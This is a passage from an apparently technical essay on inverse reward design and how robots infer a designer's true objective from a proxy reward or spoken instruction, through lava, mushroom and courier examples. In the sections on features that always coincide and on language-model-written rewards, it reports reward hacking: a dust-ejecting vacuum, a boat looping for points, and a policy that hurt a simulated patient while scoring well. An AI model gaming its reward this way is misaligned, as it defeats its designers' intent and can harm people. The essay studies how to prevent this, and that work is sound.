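The agent can learn about grass only because of the normaliser $\tilde Z(w)$. The dirt path is worth 0 to Alice whether she likes grass or not, so the numerator of the posterior is 1 in both cases. The normaliser also includes the grass path, which she could have had. Because she did not choose it, the agent infers that she probably dislikes grass.

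Now suppose the training environment had included a third path, across one square of lava, and Alice writes the same proxy as before. It gives dirt and lava the same reward, so assume the agent picks between them at random. If lava were worth −10 to her, this would be a terrible proxy, and if it were worth +5, she could have done better by writing +5. The agent is now nearly certain that she is indifferent to lava.

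| True weight on lava | Prior probability | Posterior, no lava in training | Posterior, lava path in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| +5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

So the same written zero can be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on where Alice expected the robot to drive.

This result holds even if Alice knows about lava. If she chooses a proxy only for how it performs in a training environment without lava, the lava weight doesn't affect her choice. The inference in the courier's case depended on whether the dispatcher had noticed the garden, whereas here it depends on whether the option was present in training. The two often go together, but an engineer who had thought about lava would probably add a penalty just in case, so the lack of one would be evidence about her true objective. The model leaves out that kind of foresight.

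More strangely, an explicit penalty carries no information either. If Alice had written −10 for lava, the robot would have behaved the same way in training, so the posterior for each lava weight would still be 1/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, holding that the agent should treat reward functions that produce similar behaviour in training as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. That is reasonable if the number for lava is an accident of how she built the function, but it seems wrong if she wrote it on purpose. Ordinary instructions often mention things that are not there yet, as when a dispatcher tells a courier to wait if the bridge is up. Sumers and colleagues argue for extending reward design to language partly because speakers can refer to actions and features that are not physically present.

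The claim that similar behaviour makes two rewards equally likely is also only approximately true under the formula. With the same proxies available as before, true grass weights of −1 and −10 both make the dirt path the best choice. But a designer who minds grass more loses more from a bad proxy, so they pick a good one more reliably. If the two weights start out equally likely, the posterior for −10 is 0.53.

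Other details of the model change the conclusion about grass but not the one about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice expects a somewhat noisy agent that takes each route with probability proportional to the exponential of the route's reward. Her choice of proxy then has less effect on the route, and the posterior probability that she dislikes grass falls from 0.88 to 0.72. Assuming a more reliable designer raises this probability. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* describes the extreme case, in which β grows without limit and each choice becomes a constraint on the true reward. The chosen behaviour must score at least as high under the true reward as every alternative. Alice's proxy then rules out any positive weight on grass but does not limit the weight on lava.

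*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* measures what a proxy leaves out by counting the bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. It argues that a safe objective for a very capable agent would need an impractically large number of bits. Alice's proxy contains about half a bit about grass and none about lava. The agent in that paper maximises the proxy, whereas an agent that uses inverse reward design at least has a record of what information the proxy gave it.

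For lava, the agent has only its prior to go on, like the courier whose dispatcher never noticed the garden. One of the paper's reviewers asked what to do about the prior, but acknowledged that there would be no universal answer. The prior must at least include a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that represents terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. Probably no weighted sum of those three numbers matches what Alice wants, so all the agent's candidates for the true reward would be wrong.

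### Why the normaliser is hard to compute

Adding up six proxies is easy, but with 50 features and ten possible weights for each, there would be $10^{50}$ proxies. The agent would have to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would have behaved under that proxy.

The posterior involves two normalisers. One is the denominator of Bayes' rule, which sums over all possible true rewards. It is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when standard sampling methods compare two candidates by the ratio of their probabilities, and it does not need to be computed. The other is $\tilde Z(w)$, which sums over the proxies. It depends on the candidate true reward, so it does not cancel. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at first mistook the sum over proxies for the sum over true rewards, and worried that the whole idea was confused.

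Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006) named this kind of problem "doubly intractable" in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*. A sampler is exact only if it runs for infinitely many steps, and here each step also requires an infeasible calculation. In reward design, the calculation is even harder because each term of the sum contains a planning problem.

The agent's behaviour under a given proxy does not depend on what Alice truly wants, so Mindermann and colleagues compute the routes for each proxy once and reuse them for every candidate true reward. Summing over the true rewards then takes no further planning. The number of proxies is still a problem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose two ways around it.

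#### Sampling proxies

The agent can replace the full sum with a random sample of $N$ proxies. Write $\phi_i$ for the features of the behaviour that sampled proxy $i$ produces, and $\phi_w$ for the features that the agent would obtain by optimising the candidate $w$ itself. In the preprint, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the estimate as

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_w\big) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_i\big).$$

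In the conference proceedings, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave β out of the first term. This must be a misprint, since every term in the sum that the formula approximates contains β.

They included the first term because they found it helped in practice. The grass example suggests why. Suppose the agent samples three proxies that all happen to penalise grass. Without the first term, the estimate is 3 whether Alice likes grass or not, so the agent learns nothing about her preference. With it, the estimate is 4 if she dislikes grass and about 10.4 if she likes it, because the agent accounts for how well she could have done by asking for grass. The posterior probability that she dislikes grass becomes 0.72, which is much closer to the exact 0.88 than 0.5 is.

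Ratner and colleagues use a simpler version that averages over randomly sampled proxies and omits the extra term. They then draw samples of the true reward with the Metropolis algorithm, a standard method that compares two candidates at a time.

#### Imagined demonstrations

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes:

$$Z(w) = \Big(\sum_{\xi}\exp\big(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big)\Big)^{\beta}.$$

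This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers someone's reward function by watching them perform a task. The agent works out how it would behave in training if it followed Alice's proxy. It then treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. The better it assumes she is at designing rewards, the higher β is.

In the example β is 2, so the agent calculates as if Alice had taken the dirt path twice. The formula gives someone who dislikes grass a 73% chance of taking the dirt path each time, and someone who likes grass a 27% chance. The chances of taking it twice are about 53% and 7%, which again gives a posterior of 0.88.

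The imagined demonstrations match the exact answer partly by luck, because half the proxies in the example led to each path. Suppose instead that Alice's software had offered her five different penalties for grass and only one bonus. A careless designer would then usually pick a penalty, so Alice's choice of one is weaker evidence that she dislikes grass. The exact posterior that she dislikes it falls to 0.71, but the imagined demonstrations still give 0.88, because they do not depend on which proxies were available. The courier needed the same kind of information when the dispatcher left a box on a form blank. Sampling retains this information as long as the agent samples from the proxies that Alice could have written.

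Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are not surprised that demonstrations work as a substitute for a proxy reward, because they see a proxy reward as only a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

### Features that always coincide

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a negative side effect when an agent drives through lava because the designer left lava out. Their method also covers reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. They mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust in order to collect it again. A designer could easily miss this problem if the amount of dust collected in training always matched the amount removed from the floor.

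The same analysis applies to the looping boat in CoastRunners. Suppose that in training a boat either finishes the race and earns one unit of points, or does neither. The designer's proxy puts a weight of 1 on points and 0 on finishing. Her true reward may put all the weight on points, all on finishing, or half on each. Each training route gets the same score under all three possible rewards, so her proxy can't distinguish them, and if they started out equally likely, they remain so.

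The three possibilities differ when the boat finds a loop that earns ten units of points without finishing the race. The loop is worth 10 if she cares only about points, 5 if she cares equally about points and finishing, and 0 if she cares only about finishing. Completing the race normally is worth 1 in every case. An agent that maximised its average reward over the three possibilities would go round in circles, since the loop is worth 5 on average. To prevent reward hacking, the agent has to plan cautiously as well as recognise the uncertainty.

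Hadfield-Menell and colleagues create this problem by giving their robot two sensors that agree about every kind of terrain in training. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer a proxy that relies on one sensor over a proxy that relies on the other. Later, the robot encounters squares that one sensor reads as grass and the other reads as the target.

The lava and the boat are instances of one rule. If the difference between the scores that two possible true rewards give is the same for every training route, the proxy cannot change the odds between those rewards, whatever β is. Moving from one reward to the other multiplies the numerator of the posterior and every term of $\tilde Z(w)$ by the same number, which cancels. The difference is always zero in the lava case because no route has any lava, and in the boat case because whatever a route gains from one feature it loses from the other.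 The rule also covers a training environment in which every route crosses exactly one square of lava. Alice has no way to avoid the lava there, so we can't tell from her choice whether she would like to.

A feature can vary across the training options without affecting which one is best. Mindermann and colleagues describe a shopping assistant that books flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function only until the assistant picks the best training flight, a $7 nonstop, so she never sets a penalty for overnight flights. The assistant later books a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want. Her reward function showed that she preferred the nonstop to the other training flights, but not how she would rank the flights she rejected.

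Their remedy is to restrict the proxies Alice can choose from. The assistant offers her two reward functions, both of which ignore layovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but by choosing the one that leads to the daytime flight, she reveals that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. In simulations, choices from as few as five small random menus led to better decisions in new environments than one choice from the full set of proxies. But a program made Alice's choices using the model's own likelihood, so the result doesn't show that people would choose as consistently.

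Ratner and colleagues vary the environment instead. Their designer writes a separate proxy for each of several training environments, and the agent multiplies the likelihoods, assuming that she wrote each proxy without regard to the others. A feature that is missing from one environment, or tied to another feature there, may vary freely in the next. The researchers tested this with people, who adjusted sliders until a simulated agent followed a given route. Across a grid-world task and a robot-arm task, designing the rewards separately took 51% less time than designing a single reward for all the environments. It also led to 70% less regret (the reward lost compared with the best possible plan) in environments the participants had not seen. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

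These methods can reveal a preference only if it affects behavior in some training environment. Separate proxies would help reveal Alice's preference about lava if one of the environments contained lava. Restricted menus would not help in her world of grass and dirt, because any two proxies that differ only in their lava weight would produce the same route there, and she would have no reason to choose one over the other.

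## From an uncertain objective to avoiding untested means

After interpreting Alice's proxy, her robot still considers three lava weights equally likely: −10, 0 and +5. Suppose driving over one square of lava would save 2 points compared with going round it. If lava is worth −10 to Alice, the shortcut leaves her 8 points worse off. If it is worth 0 or +5, she gains 2 or 7 points.

The three lava weights average −1.67, so the shortcut has an expected gain of 0.33 points. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore drives over the lava. A robot that has the same beliefs about what Alice wants but plans for the worst case compares a possible loss of 8 with a guaranteed 0 and goes round.

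Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that maximising expected reward over many possible reward functions is the same as planning with their mean. The mean is a single reward function, so the robot drives exactly as it would if Alice had written −1.67 for lava and it had taken that number literally. The robot has inferred how uncertain it is about lava, but this method of planning doesn't use that uncertainty.

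Such a robot can still avoid lava if its prior is pessimistic enough. If crossing saves 2 points, the robot goes around whenever the mean lava weight is below −2. Had the prior contained only −10 and 0, the mean would have been −5 and the robot would have stayed off the lava. Similarly, the courier stayed out of the garden because he already thought that dispatchers mind. But Alice's proxy left the odds among the lava weights unchanged, so nothing she wrote gave the robot a reason not to cross.

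### Planning for the worst case

To keep the robot off the lava, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add risk-averse planning. The robot draws a set $W$ of possible weights from the posterior and picks the route that scores best under the least favourable of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in W}\; w^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

They also try a stricter rule, under which the least favourable weights can change from one step $s_t$ of the route to the next:

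$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\; \min_{w \in W}\; w^{\top}\phi(s_t).$$

Suppose a shortcut saves 6 points but crosses one square of lava and one of ice, neither of which was in training. One sampled reward function gives lava −10 and ice +5, and the other gives the reverse. The two squares total −5 under either function, so by the first rule the shortcut gains 1 point and the robot takes it. The stricter rule scores each square at −10, its lowest value under either function, even though neither function gives −10 to both. The shortcut then loses 14 points, so the robot goes round.

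The stricter rule is easier to use because it gives every square a fixed score, so ordinary planning methods work. The first rule needs a method based on linear programming, because the worst score for a whole route may not be a sum of scores for its squares. In a preliminary comparison, the choice between the two rules affected the results most, and the stricter rule was much more robust.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this happens because the robot has only a limited number of samples. Under the stricter rule, one sample can supply the bad weight for lava and another the bad weight for ice. The first rule needs a single sample in which both are bad. If each terrain independently has a one-in-three chance of a bad weight in any sample, only one sample in nine has bad weights for both, and with five unfamiliar terrains only one in 243 has bad weights for all five.

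The posterior still matters because it determines which reward functions are likely to be sampled. After training without lava, a weight of −10 has a probability of one in three, so ten samples will include it 98% of the time. In the earlier variation where one training path crossed lava, its probability was about 0.0001, so ten samples would include it about 0.1% of the time. That robot would almost always take the shortcut, even though Alice had given lava the same weight of zero. With ten thousand samples, however, −10 would probably turn up, and the robot would then avoid lava that Alice almost certainly doesn't mind.

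Risk-averse planning also stops the looping boat, because the loop is worth nothing if the designer cares only about finishing.

The robot's caution is limited by the worst reward its prior allows. In the lava example that is −10, so the robot would still cross if the shortcut saved 11 points. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) sets no such limit. Its agent has a proxy reward and a reference policy, which is a known way of behaving. The agent assumes that the true reward has a given correlation with the proxy in the situations the reference policy visits, and it plans for the worst reward that fits this assumption. In situations the reference policy never visits, the correlation doesn't constrain the reward, which can be arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy had never touched lava, no saving would justify crossing it.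 This comes close to forbidding whatever is untested, but the prohibition comes from the planner and would be the same whatever the designer thought about lava.

### Choosing a reference point

A robot that plans for the worst case can change its route when the zero point of a feature moves, even though that zero point is arbitrary. So far, the lava feature has been 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the way round. Suppose Alice's software subtracts one from it, making it 0 for the shortcut and −1 for the way round. The difference in reward between the two routes stays the same under each possible lava weight.

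| Lava feature | Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut 1, way round 0 | Shortcut | −8 | 2 | 7 | 0.33 | −8 |
| | Way round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut 0, way round −1 | Shortcut | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Way round | 10 | 0 | −5 | 1.67 | −5 |

The shortcut's average advantage is 0.33 in both versions, but a robot that plans for the worst case goes around the lava in the first version and drives over it in the second. Whichever route has a feature value of zero looks safe, because its score doesn't depend on the unknown weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards are relative and that a risk-averse planner needs a reference point to compare them with, and they tried three.

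The first reference point is the robot's starting state, whose features are set to zero. A robot that is very unsure about every route then tends to stay where it is. The second is the average of the features that the robot would have collected by following the proxy in training, so a robot in doubt tries to repeat its training behavior. Neither the starting square nor the training routes contain lava in this example, so both reference points lead the robot to go around it.

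The third reference point compares each route with the other routes available. For each sampled $w$, the planner subtracts

$$c_w = \log \sum_{\xi} \exp\big(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big),$$

which is large when some route would earn a lot under $w$. With only two routes, this is close to asking how much reward the robot might miss by choosing the wrong one. Crossing could cost it about 8 points, if lava is worth −10. Going round could cost it about 7, if lava is worth +5. It goes round, but only just, and if the prior had included +7 instead of +5, it would have crossed.

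The training average worked best in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because their test maps were similar to the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. The courier has a similar choice. If he compares the garden with his usual routes, he avoids it, but if he compares it with the fastest route available, he has to count the delay as a possible loss too.

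### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design together with risk-averse planning in a grid world they call Lavaland. The robot moves up, down, left or right towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared the share of runs in which their robot touched lava with the share for a robot that followed the proxy reward literally.

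In the two simpler versions, the robot could identify the terrain directly. One version tested for side effects and had a separate feature for lava. The other tested for reward hacking and used the two sensors from the earlier example, only one of which reads lava as the target.

The two harder versions had no feature for lava. Each square had 50 numbers, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on its terrain. In one version, the researchers took 1,000 samples of the three known terrains and fitted a linear function to predict each terrain's intended reward from the 50 numbers. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and assigned the rewards to the labels.

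The robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava more often than the literal one, and it was also less likely to drive onto squares that resembled the target to only one sensor. The results were essentially the same in the version with 50 raw numbers. Many sets of 50 weights would have produced the same driving over grass and dirt, and some of them give lava a low score, so the robot could avoid lava without having a concept of it.

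The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier has to give each lava square one of the three familiar labels, and there is a good chance it labels at least one as the target. A literal robot then heads for that square. The robot that uses inverse reward design has to explain driving based on the labels with a linear function of the raw numbers, and that function may not fit well. Caution about the unfamiliar only helps if the robot can tell that something is unfamiliar. Similarly, a courier who mistook the garden for a public park wouldn't hesitate.

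No human designers took part in these experiments. In the simpler versions, the researchers picked the proxy at random, and in the harder ones they chose the rewards themselves. The experiments therefore show that the method can handle an omission the researchers built in, but not that people make such omissions or choose rewards in the way the likelihood assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave studies with people to future work, along with the case of designers who make systematic mistakes.

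The measure also favours caution. It counts every run that touches lava but not what the robot missed by staying away, so a robot that never left its starting square would get a perfect score. The preliminary comparison of planners used the two simpler versions, so the results for those versions may somewhat overstate how well they perform.

### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Suppose the unfamiliar square might be worth −10, 0 or +100, with equal probability. Crossing it would gain 32 points on average, including the 2 points saved by not going around. But the worst case is still −8, so the robot goes around if the reference point is the starting state or the training average.

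Inference seems unable to fix this. Neither gold nor lava was in training, so the weight of each keeps its prior, and a robot that doesn't already know the difference has to treat both the same way. People would tell them apart because they already know that gold is valuable and lava is dangerous. A robot with that knowledge in its prior wouldn't need such strict caution.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much expected value an agent gives up by being cautious. Its agent infers rewards from demonstrations instead of from a proxy. In one small example, the agent knows the reward of every square except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The demonstration it sees fits both cutting through the unknown square and going round it. When the agent plans with the mean, it values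 cutting through at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it cuts through. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, the value of cutting through falls to 2.7, so it goes round.

They then compared cautious and ordinary planning on 100 random grids of 64 squares, where the demonstrations covered at most 25 squares. The cautious agent maximised its average return over the worst tenth of the plausible reward functions, while the ordinary agent planned with the mean. On a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the best possible, the cautious agent scored 66.9 under the true reward, compared with 70.8 for the ordinary agent. Its return averaged over all plausible rewards was about 17 points lower. Its return over the worst tenth was only slightly higher, at 49.7 compared with 49.0, and that difference is well within the margin of error.

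Caution had a better trade-off with a slower method that approximates the posterior more accurately. The worst-tenth return rose from 59.9 to 62.1, and the score under the true reward hardly changed. So the downside of caution may come partly from being cautious about the wrong things.

Bajgar and colleagues also evaluated the truly best policy using only the evidence available to the agent. Over the worst tenth of plausible rewards, it scored −4.1, slightly worse than the 0 that random behaviour earns under the true reward. The best policy goes through squares that no demonstration covered, and a cautious agent cannot know that they are safe.

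### Asking the designer

The robot could do better by asking Alice what lava was worth before choosing a route. It would then gain 0, 2 or 7 points, depending on her answer, or 3 on average, compared with 0.33 for crossing without asking and 0 for going round. Asking would still be worthwhile if it took 2 points off the robot's score.

A robot certain that lava was worth −10 would also go around it, but would gain nothing by asking. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues more generally that uncertainty about what a person wants gives a machine an incentive to seek that person's supervision.

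#### Separate rewards for separate environments

Ratner and colleagues give the robot more evidence before it starts work by asking designers for a separate proxy reward in each training environment. They tested this with 30 people designing rewards for five grid worlds and 60 people designing rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. In the grid worlds, the average rating for speed and ease of use was 5.49 for designing separate rewards, compared with 2.35 for designing a single reward for all five.

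In further experiments, the advantage appeared when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain, but largely disappeared when each contained only two or all five. The time saved was clear with five environments but not statistically significant with three, seven or nine.

Ratner and colleagues also counted how many reward functions would produce the desired route in each environment. When there were many, participants finished faster, but the rewards they wrote led to more regret in new environments. Alice's world of grass and dirt is an extreme case, because any weight on lava would produce the desired route there.

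Participants saw the route they were supposed to produce, so unlike real designers, they didn't have to work out what they wanted. Ratner and colleagues also plan with the mean of the posterior, which they acknowledge ignores uncertainty. If none of the environments contained lava, their robot would take Alice's shortcut.

#### Choosing the most useful question

In Mindermann and colleagues' method, the designer chooses from small menus of reward functions, and the agent picks the menu, looking for the one with the highest expected information gain. This gain is the unpredictability of the designer's answer minus what would remain if the agent already knew her true reward, and the subtraction matters in the lava case.

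Suppose the robot offers Alice two proxies that differ only in their lava weight. She has no reason to prefer either, so she may as well toss a coin. Her answer has one bit of unpredictability, the most possible with two options. But it would have one bit even if the robot knew exactly what she wanted, so the expected information gain is zero. A robot that always asked the question whose answer it could least predict might well start with this one.

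In simulations with up to 20 questions, menus of five reward functions chosen this way led to much less regret in new environments than random menus or ordinary inverse reward design. The two tasks were choosing among 100 flights described by 20 features and moving around a grid containing 20 hot or cold objects. The agent built each menu one reward function at a time, which worked as well as searching 10,000 random menus.

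The agent can also fix most of the weights and ask the designer to set one or a few, perhaps with sliders. By asking about simple weighted sums, the agent could learn true rewards that also depended on combinations of features. Since no question can reveal the weight of a feature missing from training, such as lava, Mindermann and colleagues suggest actively choosing the environments as well.

#### Proposing difficult environments

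*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) does this for a simplified driving task. A car has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The designer writes a reward that works in the first environment. The system then randomly samples other environments, estimates how much it would learn from the designer's reward for each, and proposes the most informative one. The designer revises the reward, and the process repeats.

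With simulated designers, proposing environments this way produced better rewards than proposing them at random or proposing the most crowded ones. The useful environments often looked easy, such as a fairly empty road where the current reward made the car crash. Crowded roads tended to repeat difficulties the designer had already dealt with.

He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts designed rewards over four rounds for each of three ways of choosing environments, with three randomised runs of each, for a total of 36 designs. With no known true reward for comparison, the researchers counted seven kinds of bad driving, such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average. They also exposed problems that the count missed, including near-collisions.

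This is the best evidence that the approach helps people who are designing a reward to their own taste, although the group was small and the task simple. But the system can only propose what its simulator can generate. The study used about 274,000 development environments, which differed only in where the cars and cones started. He and Dragan warn that if the robot later works in very different environments, it may fail in ways nobody anticipated. The system could propose an environment with lava only if somebody had put lava in the simulator, so someone still has to think of it, even if the designer doesn't.

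In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) postpones the questions until the robot is in use. The robot works through batches of real-world environments, which may contain unknown features. It asks the designer a fixed number of questions about each environment and uses what it has learned in the next batch. Meanwhile, a risk-averse planner keeps it to routes whose rewards are fairly certain. Alice's robot would go round the lava at first, ask her about it, and take the shortcut later if she didn't mind. This combination seems the most sensible for a means nobody anticipated, because Alice has to think about lava only after the robot has found some. It works only if there is a way round the lava and Alice is available to answer.

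### When language models write the rewards

All of these methods assume that a person adjusts a reward function until the behaviour looks right. Increasingly, a language model does this work. It writes several reward programs, a training run produces a policy for each, and the model revises the best program based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robot tasks. In one round of a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight reward programs that all passed the initial checks, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

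The main assumption of inverse reward design is that designers choose a proxy for the behaviour it produces in training, and one result fits this. The study measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward. Across four systems and ten robot-arm tasks, this distance fell significantly over five rounds in only one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. It also had almost no correlation with performance. The models were improving the behaviour without getting closer to the benchmark's own reward, so it would be a mistake to read much into the exact numbers they wrote.

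Automated design could make the inference easier. The robot normally has to guess which other proxies Alice might have written, but an automated search can record every reward it tried and how each one performed.

The robot could learn less from that record, because many of these systems choose rewards by their benchmark score, which is itself a proxy for what people want. Two of the study's authors watched the resulting behaviour. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two authors judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

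Two raters are too few to settle what counts as natural, but hardly anyone would dispute their judgement about the arm. If a search selects a reward by its score, inverse reward design can at best recover what the score measures. Here the score was high despite the force, so the robot could not have learned from the chosen reward that the patient would object.

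## Instructions treated as reward design

Most people tell a machine what they want in words instead of writing a reward function. Inverse reward design can handle words too, if the speaker chooses them the way Alice chooses her proxy, based on what the listener will do in response. In the basic rational speech act model, the speaker cares only about what the listener will believe.

### Choosing words for their results

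Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, imagine a speaker whose friend is about to step into a busy street. If the speaker only wanted to inform the friend, she could just as well mention a passing cloud as an oncoming car. If she had already decided what the friend should do, she might say "Cross after that car passes!" If she wanted the friend to choose well, she might say "Look both ways!", which also covers cars she can't see and still helps at the next street.

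They modeled each speaker and found that all three choose the same words in standard reference games. In these games, one object is right and all the others are equally wrong, so a listener with the correct belief also picks the right object. Frank and Goodman's results therefore fit a speaker who cares about actions just as well as one who cares about beliefs.

The formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* already had a speaker who chooses an instruction based on the reward of the routes it allows. One example in the paper is "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys this instruction, so a literal listener would consider standing still as good as any other dry route. A pragmatic robot should move, because someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

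### The horizon

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, add the horizon $H$, the number of situations the speaker expects her words to cover. She can see the first situation but not the later ones. Write $s$ for the set of actions available in a situation, $\phi(a)$ for the features of action $a$, and $w$ for the weights in her true reward. After hearing utterance $u$, the literal listener takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_L(a \mid u, s)$. The present utility of the utterance is the reward she can expect from what he does next:

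$$U_{\text{present}}(u \mid s, w) = \sum_{a \in s} w^{\top}\phi(a)\;\pi_L(a \mid u, s).$$

The future utility is the same quantity averaged over the situations he might face later, each weighted by its probability $P(s')$:

$$U_{\text{future}}(u \mid w) = \sum_{s'} P(s')\; U_{\text{present}}(u \mid s', w).$$

The speaker mixes the two according to the horizon,

$$U(u \mid w, s, H) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}},$$

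and chooses each utterance with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta U)$, as before.

When $H$ is 1, the future term disappears, and the speaker has the same goal as Alice when she writes her proxy. Sumers and colleagues point out in their shorter paper that a pragmatic listener who knows that situation and applies Bayes' rule is doing inverse reward design. The only simplification is that the listener takes a single action in each situation instead of following a route.

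A speaker with a longer horizon has a reason to mention things she expects the listener to meet later, such as lava. The listener can then learn about them from what she says. Alice's proxy couldn't convey this information.

### Instructions and descriptions

The running example in *How to talk so AI will learn* is a guide who helps tourists pick mushrooms. Green mushrooms are worth 2, red ones 0 and blue ones −2. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1, and a solid colour makes no difference. That gives nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch contains three of them. Only the guide knows these values.

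The guide can give an instruction or a description. An instruction names one kind of mushroom to take. Sumers and colleagues call it a partial policy because it determines the choice only in patches where that kind is growing. In other patches, a literal tourist picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2", and applies to every patch.

Suppose the patch in view contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a spotted blue one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). The table gives a literal tourist's average reward after each of three messages, calculated from the paper's settings.

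| Message | Reward in this patch | Average reward in later patches | Best of the three when |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | H = 1 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.99 | 0.96 | H = 2 to 6 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | H = 7 or more |

The last message is useless in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it is the most useful on a long trip. As the horizon lengthens, the paper's simulated guide moves through the same topics, from the spotted red mushroom to blue and then to green. Instructions become more attractive when each patch contains more mushrooms, because a single feature is then less likely to pick out the best one.

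### How far ahead the speaker was looking

The horizon also affects what a listener should conclude from an omission. Suppose the courier can reach today's address by a canal path, worth 1 to the dispatcher, or by road, worth 0. On later deliveries he will have to choose between the road and a short cut through somebody's garden. The short cut is worth −2 if the dispatcher minds about gardens and 0 if she doesn't, and he initially thinks the two possibilities equally likely. She has time for one remark, either "take the canal path" or "keep out of gardens". A literal courier chooses at random when her remark doesn't settle which route to take, and β is 2. She says "take the canal path".

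| What the courier assumes about the dispatcher | Probability that she minds about gardens |
|---|---|
| She was thinking only of today (H = 1) | 50% |
| She was thinking of four deliveries and expected gardens (H = 4) | 28% |
| She was thinking of four deliveries and expected no gardens (H = 4) | 50% |
| She expected gardens later, but H could equally well be 1 or 4 | 42% |

If she was looking four deliveries ahead and expected gardens, she would probably have used her one remark to keep him out of them, so her silence suggests that she doesn't mind. The simulated tourist in *How to talk so AI will learn* reasons in a similar way. After hearing that green is worth 2, it infers that any texture is unlikely to be very good or very bad. In both cases, silence about something the speaker expected suggests that it doesn't matter much to her, which is closer to permission than to prohibition.

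The inference goes wrong if she was thinking only of today. A courier who wrongly assumes the longer horizon lowers his estimate to 28% and may cross a garden she minds him crossing. Sumers and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake with speakers whose horizon was 1. Pragmatic listeners who assumed a longer horizon generalised too broadly and earned less than listeners who took the words literally.

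Their remedy is for the listener to infer the horizon and the reward together:

$$P_{L_1}(w \mid s, u) \propto \sum_{H} P_{S_1}(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(w).$$

This works because the speaker's choice of words is also evidence about the horizon. Speakers tend to give instructions when thinking about the present and descriptions when thinking further ahead. Hearing an instruction about today's route raises the courier's probability that $H$ is 1 from 50% to 65%, so he treats her silence about gardens as weaker evidence and ends up at 42%. In the simulations, inferring the horizon removed the risk of doing worse than a literal listener, though it led to more cautious conclusions about reward.

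Joint inference only partly identifies which situations the speaker had in mind. $H$ is the number of situations, but their contents depend on $P(s')$, which the modellers supply. In the mushroom example, $P(s')$ covers every possible patch of three mushrooms, so a later patch is unseen only in that the guide doesn't know which familiar mushrooms it will contain.

An unanticipated means is one that $P(s')$ leaves out. If no situation the speaker considered contains a garden, the weight on gardens drops out of her utility whatever $H$ is, and the listener keeps his prior, as the third row of the table shows. A longer horizon therefore lets a speaker's words cover lava that isn't there yet, but only if she has thought of lava.

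A listener might also wonder whether the speaker had missed something. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) discusses related models of speakers who plan a series of alerts as a situation changes. Researchers had tested those models only on simulated listeners, which don't allow for the speaker having overlooked something. The pragmatic tourist similarly allows for uncertainty about how far ahead the guide was looking, but not for the possibility that there is a mushroom she doesn't know about.

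### The mushroom experiment

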